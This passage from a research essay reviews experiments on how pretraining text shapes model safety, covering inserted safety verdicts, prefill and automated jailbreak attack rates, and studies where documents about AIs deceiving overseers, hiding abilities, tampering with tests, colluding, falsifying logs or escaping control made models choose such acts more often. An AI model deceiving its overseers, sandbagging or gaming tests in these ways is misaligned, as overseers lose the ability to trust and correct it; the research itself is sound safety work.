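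The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens under five conditions. The baseline kept all four kinds of statement, and the other four conditions changed the text as listed in the next table. After post-training, all the models refused plain harmful questions, so the researchers used two harder tests. They supplied the beginning of the model's answer in one test, and first trained the model further on harmless questions in the other. The table also shows how often each model then gave a harmful answer.

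| Change to the training text | When researchers began the answer | After harmless further training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| All statements about dangerous outcomes removed | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Harmful statements rewritten to call the act dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed and verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing the harmful statements wasn't enough, because the model could work out the answers from what remained. It had learned that drug B causes heart failure and, from safe outcomes, how to name a drug that produces a given effect.

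In MedSafetyWorld, rewriting did even worse than removal, probably because the rewritten statements condemned the harmful act but still showed how to commit it by connecting the drug with the outcome. But the condemnations came from a fixed template, so this result is weak evidence against the varied explanations in Maini and colleagues' data. It is even weaker evidence about hateful speech, where the harm seldom depends on a hidden fact.

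Removing all statements about dangerous outcomes lowered the model's general accuracy from 73.5% to 53.9%, while the model trained with verdicts scored 75.0%. The researchers conclude that the broader filter discards too much useful knowledge. But the drop doesn't show that the filtered model became worse at anything except questions about dangerous side effects, which the accuracy test includes and which the model had no chance to learn in pretraining. If a third of the test consisted of such questions and the model got them all wrong, its accuracy would fall to about 49% even if the filter had done no other damage.

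### Results with real web text

The researchers also pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The model trained with verdicts recognised 91.22% of unsafe text, compared with 80.35% for a model that had safety training only after pretraining. Its precision, the share of flagged text that was unsafe, was lower, at 94.89% compared with 97.75%. For every 1,000 unsafe texts, it caught about 109 more than the other model and raised about 30 more false alarms.

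The verdicts also affected what the models wrote. Before post-training, the attack success rate was 2.92% for the base model trained with verdicts and 9.89% for the one trained without them. Neither model had yet trained on example conversations, so this is good evidence that the verdicts in the pretraining data had an effect of their own.

After post-training, the researchers again tested the models by supplying the beginning of an answer to a harmful request. According to the paper's first version, the attack succeeded 65.2% of the time on the ordinary model and 6.4% on the one with verdicts. The rate for Maini and colleagues' released model was 60.9%, but that model trained on about six times as much text from a different mixture, so the comparison isn't controlled. The scoring also counted an answer as safe if it contained a verdict of "unsafe", even if harmful text came before the verdict.

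In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the distance between verdicts. They trained models with 360 million parameters and tested them by supplying the beginning of an answer and by running an automated attack that searches for effective prompts.

| Maximum passage length | Attack success when researchers began the answer | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 21.2% | 4.4% |
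| 200 words | 27.0% | 29.8% |
| 300 words | 39.4% | 24.2% |
| 1,000 words | 33.0% | 6.4% |

The researchers conclude that more frequent verdicts make a model more robust. The shortest passages gave the best results, but passages of 1,000 words did better than passages of 300 on both tests, so there is no steady trend. The differences between the longer lengths may be due to chance.

The protection depends heavily on who controls any later training. A company that lets customers train its model through its own service can insert safety judgments into the customers' examples, or mix in some of its original post-training data. With such precautions, the attack success rate after training on school mathematics was 0%, compared with 20.75% without them. After training on harmful answers, it was 7%, compared with 79.50%.

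The researchers also tried adding to each verdict a short hint about what the next passage would contain, but the attack success rate for the model with hints still rose from 0% to 33.5% after the mathematics training. The method offers little protection against deliberate misuse of open models, because anyone who downloads one can train it without verdicts.

### Regular verdicts and human reactions

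People's reactions usually come after the text they judge, as the inserted verdicts do. Moderation notices and the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole are naturally occurring labels of this kind. To predict any of them, a model has to judge what it has just read. Safety Reflection Pretraining is therefore the closest experimental counterpart to learning from human reactions, though the two differ greatly.

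Unlike human reactions, inserted verdicts follow every passage, and a verdict of "Safe" has a clear meaning. Many offensive posts get no reply, and it is unclear what that silence means.

It isn't clear how much the share of labelled text matters. The advantage of 100-word passages suggests that frequent labels help, while the reported success of PaLM 2's markers suggests that labelling part of the data can be enough. Researchers could test this by deleting most of the labels at random and leaving everything else the same. They could also reverse some of the remaining labels to imitate disagreement.

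When people's replies to a kind of post are divided, a model can't predict any one of them with much confidence. A classifier, by contrast, always gives the same passage the same verdict, so a model can learn to predict its verdicts almost perfectly. This gives the model a clearer lesson, but only in one classifier's standards, including its mistakes, with no sign that reasonable people might disagree.

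The classifier's standards are also narrower than morality. It checks for categories such as violence and illegal acts, so it would probably mark a story about reading a partner's diary as "Safe", even though most people would say the narrator was in the wrong. The label "Unsafe: Violent" also doesn't indicate who might get hurt, whereas the teacher in the hostel thread mentioned two children in her class.

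Inserted verdicts could interfere with what a model learns from replies like hers. Suppose the man's call to smash windows ends one passage and her rebuttal begins the next. The researchers' software would put a verdict of "unsafe" and an end-of-text marker between them. Her reply would stay in the training data, but the marker normally separates unrelated documents, so the model might not learn that she was answering him.

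## What warnings about AI misconduct teach models

A warning against an act usually has to describe it. When the wrongdoer is a person, like the man in the hostel thread, the warning describes someone other than the model. But the web also contains many warnings about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, and developers tell their assistants that they are AIs. A model could learn from such warnings that AIs behave this way, and then do so itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting on aims that conflict with what an AI's developers or users want. Experiments have produced causal evidence of the effect, mostly with synthetic documents and simple tests.

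### The author's opinion and the character's next move

Suppose that in 100 web texts, an AI discovers a security gap that would let it escape its developers' control. In 70 of them the AI exploits the gap, which the author presents as a danger, and in the other 30 it reports the gap. All 100 authors think exploiting the gap would be wrong, so a model predicting their opinion should condemn it every time. But a model predicting what the AI does next should give exploitation a probability of 70%.

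A prompt that begins "You are an AI" leads the model to predict how an AI would act, and the warnings describe AIs that misbehave. The disapproval in the warnings might still help, because post-training tries to give the assistant a good character, and the warnings show which acts a good character avoids. Only an experiment can show whether the misconduct or the disapproval has more effect.

### Removing and adding text about AI

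Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed mainly in what it contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed every document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text.

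The training data for other models kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaves badly in one set and well in the other. Both sets include research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

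| Text about AI | Covered questions | Textbook questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad conduct added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad conduct added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
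| Good conduct added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Good conduct added after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Documents about good conduct had a very large effect, including on the textbook questions. Documents about bad conduct had a small effect when the researchers spread them throughout training, and no effect on the textbook questions. They had a much larger effect when the models saw them late in training, even though the models then saw about a tenth as many tokens from them.

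The 45% for ordinary web text may partly reflect the order of the answers. The researchers put each question to the models with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The model with ordinary text was the most inclined to choose by position. This bias can't explain the drop to 9%, but it makes the gap between 45% and 31%, which is the evidence about natural text, somewhat less secure. The researchers also trained each model only once.

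The filter removed text about AI in general, not just warnings, including science fiction and technical articles about machine learning. The warnings it caught included an article listing six types of AI that ethical developers should avoid. The drop to 31% shows that natural text about AI, taken as a whole, made misaligned answers more likely, but not whether the warnings were responsible.

### Whether the negative documents condemn anything

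The documents about bad conduct mostly explain it rather than condemn it, so their effect is not direct evidence about condemnation. The researchers asked the models that wrote the documents to explain how the AI acted, why it did so, and why it wouldn't choose the alternative, with a focus on its "preferences and propensities". They did not ask for a judgment of the act, and they used the same wording for both sets of documents.

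The paper prints long extracts from six randomly chosen negative documents, and about half are warnings. A textbook chapter presents an AI that hides its abilities during a test as a cautionary case study and states that it does not aim to endorse deception. A research paper about an AI that lies to avoid an audit promises ways to prevent this, and a news article about AIs conspiring against their overseers recommends stronger safeguards. A lecture explains in a neutral tone an AI's reasons for secretly influencing its future versions. In a science fiction passage, the narrator comes close to admiring an AI that also hides its abilities, presenting this as patience in the service of doing good later.

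None of the six extracts treats the act as plainly wrong the way the teacher in the hostel thread does. Six documents are far too few to represent millions, but nothing in the instructions suggests that the rest contain much condemnation.

The experiment shows that detailed accounts of why an AI misbehaves, some of them framed as warnings, can make a base model more likely to choose misbehaviour. It can't show how condemnation changes this effect, because no model was trained on the same stories with clear condemnation added or with the cautionary remarks removed. Condemnation might cancel the effect, or it might make no difference because the AI in the story still misbehaves.

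The positive documents are closer to human reactions than the negative ones in one respect. In many positive documents, the AI considers the bad option, sees its appeal and rejects it for stated reasons. The objection comes from the character whose role the model will later play, not from an outside author as in a warning. This might be why the positive documents worked so well, but the researchers did not compare them with documents in which the AI behaves well without being tempted.

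An earlier Anthropic study shows that a model can learn some misconduct even from text that denies it. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does it. Neither set contained an example of reward hacking.

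In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. But both sets increased how often the model reasoned about maximising its reward, from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first and to 2.2% with the second. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the reassuring documents described following the user's wishes as the best way to get a high reward. Those documents encouraged good behaviour but also presented reward as the goal.

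### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training. When the researchers then told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the model trained with added text about good conduct chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It also remained less likely to choose the misaligned action after further training on coding and multiple-choice questions.

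The model that had seen bad conduct throughout training ended up at 21%, better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target that behaviour, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan text. This may be right, but the models that saw such documents late in training stayed worse than the model trained on ordinary text, at 42% and 43%. The early-exposure model's rate had also begun to fall at the start of midtraining, while it was still receiving documents about misconduct, and the researchers can't explain why. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of these results.

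The post-training may have been unusually weak on the behaviour tested. Its safety examples mostly covered dangerous or toxic requests from users, while the test was about AIs deceiving their overseers or seeking power. Post-training that covered those situations directly might have left a smaller gap.

Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects of their documents, such as deception and tampering with the tests that check a program. Smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery sometimes remained. In a further experiment, they trained models to be helpful, which hid most of the difference between them, and then rewarded them for hacking. The models trained on documents claiming that Claude often hacks went on to seek reward much more than the others, so the helpfulness training had not fully removed the documents' effect.

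The AI Futures Project emphasises the drop after post-training. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually requires text that is extremely prominent in the training data and little or no later training against the behaviour. The group also considers its own writing a negligible contribution. It has an interest in the question because it wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AIs that deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues used that scenario as a source of test questions.

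The argument is convincing about any single story but less so about natural text as a whole, since removing most text about AI lowered the rate without anyone making a particular story prominent. After post-training, though, that difference was only six points. *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in Transformer, quotes Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher whose essay named self-fulfilling misalignment, as saying the problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

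### OpenAI's larger test

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether the effect extends to more capable models and more realistic situations. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents, another on the same number of negative documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

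On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the version with positive documents did best and the version with negative documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three versions chose the aligned action more often. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold consistently across seven tests that used chat or written scenarios, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and blackmail. On five of them, the version trained on positive documents and the version trained on negative documents scored about the same. The positive version did better on the blackmail test, and the negative version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with no added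 documents on every test.

In the last group of tests, the model acted as an agent, for example on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The positive version was the least likely to collude with other agents or falsify logs, but it did the worst on a task about checking long documents.

The two studies found similar results on questions that closely resemble the documents, but their researchers disagree about how much that matters. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as they do for general ability, while OpenAI's researchers conclude that the documents did not meaningfully improve their model. Tice and colleagues had not tested reasoning training or agents, so OpenAI's results limit their claim more than they contradict it. OpenAI also trained its model on only 340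 million tokens of these documents, in one block after pretraining, and its researchers acknowledge that using more documents or introducing them earlier might work better.

OpenAI tentatively attributes the chat results to both sets of documents making alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, a description of misconduct could help a model however the story ends. But the comparison version skipped the training on documents. Without a fourth version trained on unrelated articles, such as ones about gardening, nobody can tell whether the subject of the documents mattered or whether any extra articles would have helped.

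### The case against deleting the warnings

The strongest argument for keeping warnings about AI in the training data, despite the fall from 45% to 31%, is that a model may need them later, if it learns to cheat in reinforcement learning. Rewards are never perfect, so a model will eventually find a way to cheat, such as changing the test instead of fixing the program. A model that had read nothing about reward hacking would probably try this less often. But once it had cheated and been rewarded, it would know less about why people object to the behaviour. It might then draw a worse general lesson from its success and be less able to recognise and correct the mistake.

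Research at Anthropic supports the idea that what a model learns depends on context. *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. Strict instructions against cheating made the model's behavior worse, possibly because a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules in general, not just to change a test. The result shows that telling a model what an act means can change what it learns from the act, but also that a prohibition can do harm if training then rewards the prohibited act.

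Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering either. Once they had added documents about good conduct, removing the rest of the text about AI reduced misaligned answers only from 9% to 7% after post-training. They consider that too little to justify the effort and the risk of losing useful data. O'Brien, a coauthor, has since described the benefit of filtering as modest, and points out that the paper doesn't recommend that people stop writing about the dangers of AI. A model trained without this text would also be a poor assistant to anyone who studies those dangers or makes policy about them.

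They do see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

A developer could also keep the accounts of misconduct and change what they imply about AI in general. O'Brien's group has tried adding text that explains misbehaviour away, so that a model doesn't treat it as typical of its own character. The first results were modestly positive, though O'Brien does not consider the method ready for products. In related work that O'Brien describes, models misbehave in a mode marked by a special token and stay aligned outside it.

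### From AI characters to human wrongdoers

None of these experiments changed the training text about people, and there are several reasons to expect text about human wrongdoing to work differently. The first is the role the model plays. In a warning about AI, the wrongdoer is an AI and the person who objects is usually human, so telling a model that it is an AI puts it in the wrongdoer's role. In the hostel thread, both the man and the teacher are human, and nothing in an assistant's prompt puts it in the man's role. If post-training selects helpful and considerate characters, the assistant is more like the teacher.

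There is also less existing text about AIs than about people. Tice and colleagues found few natural documents about AIs behaving well when they assembled examples to test their filter, whereas novels, news and forums are full of people behaving decently. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 texts describe an AI facing some temptation, and that it yields in half of them. Adding 9,000 texts in which it resists lowers that share to 5%. If a million texts describe people facing the same temptation, and they also yield in half, adding 9,000 in which they resist lowers the share only to 49.6%. A modest number of documents could therefore change a model's predictions about AIs while barely changing its predictions about people.

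The effects didn't spread far even within text about AI. The added documents hardly changed the base models' scores on broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, but this improved the test scores far less than documents about the tested situations did. Anthropic had more success with stories about well-behaved AIs. When Tice and colleagues trained their models further on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Even the model with added examples of good conduct recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

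*Story Imprinting* showed experimentally that traits can nevertheless pass from human characters to an assistant, so descriptions of human wrongdoers may be harmful. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could ask them to judge the man in the hostel thread or to help him write his next post. If the models trained on extra text about good AI conduct answered the same way as those trained on extra text about bad AI conduct, that would be evidence that what they had learned about AIs did not affect how they respond to human wrongdoing.
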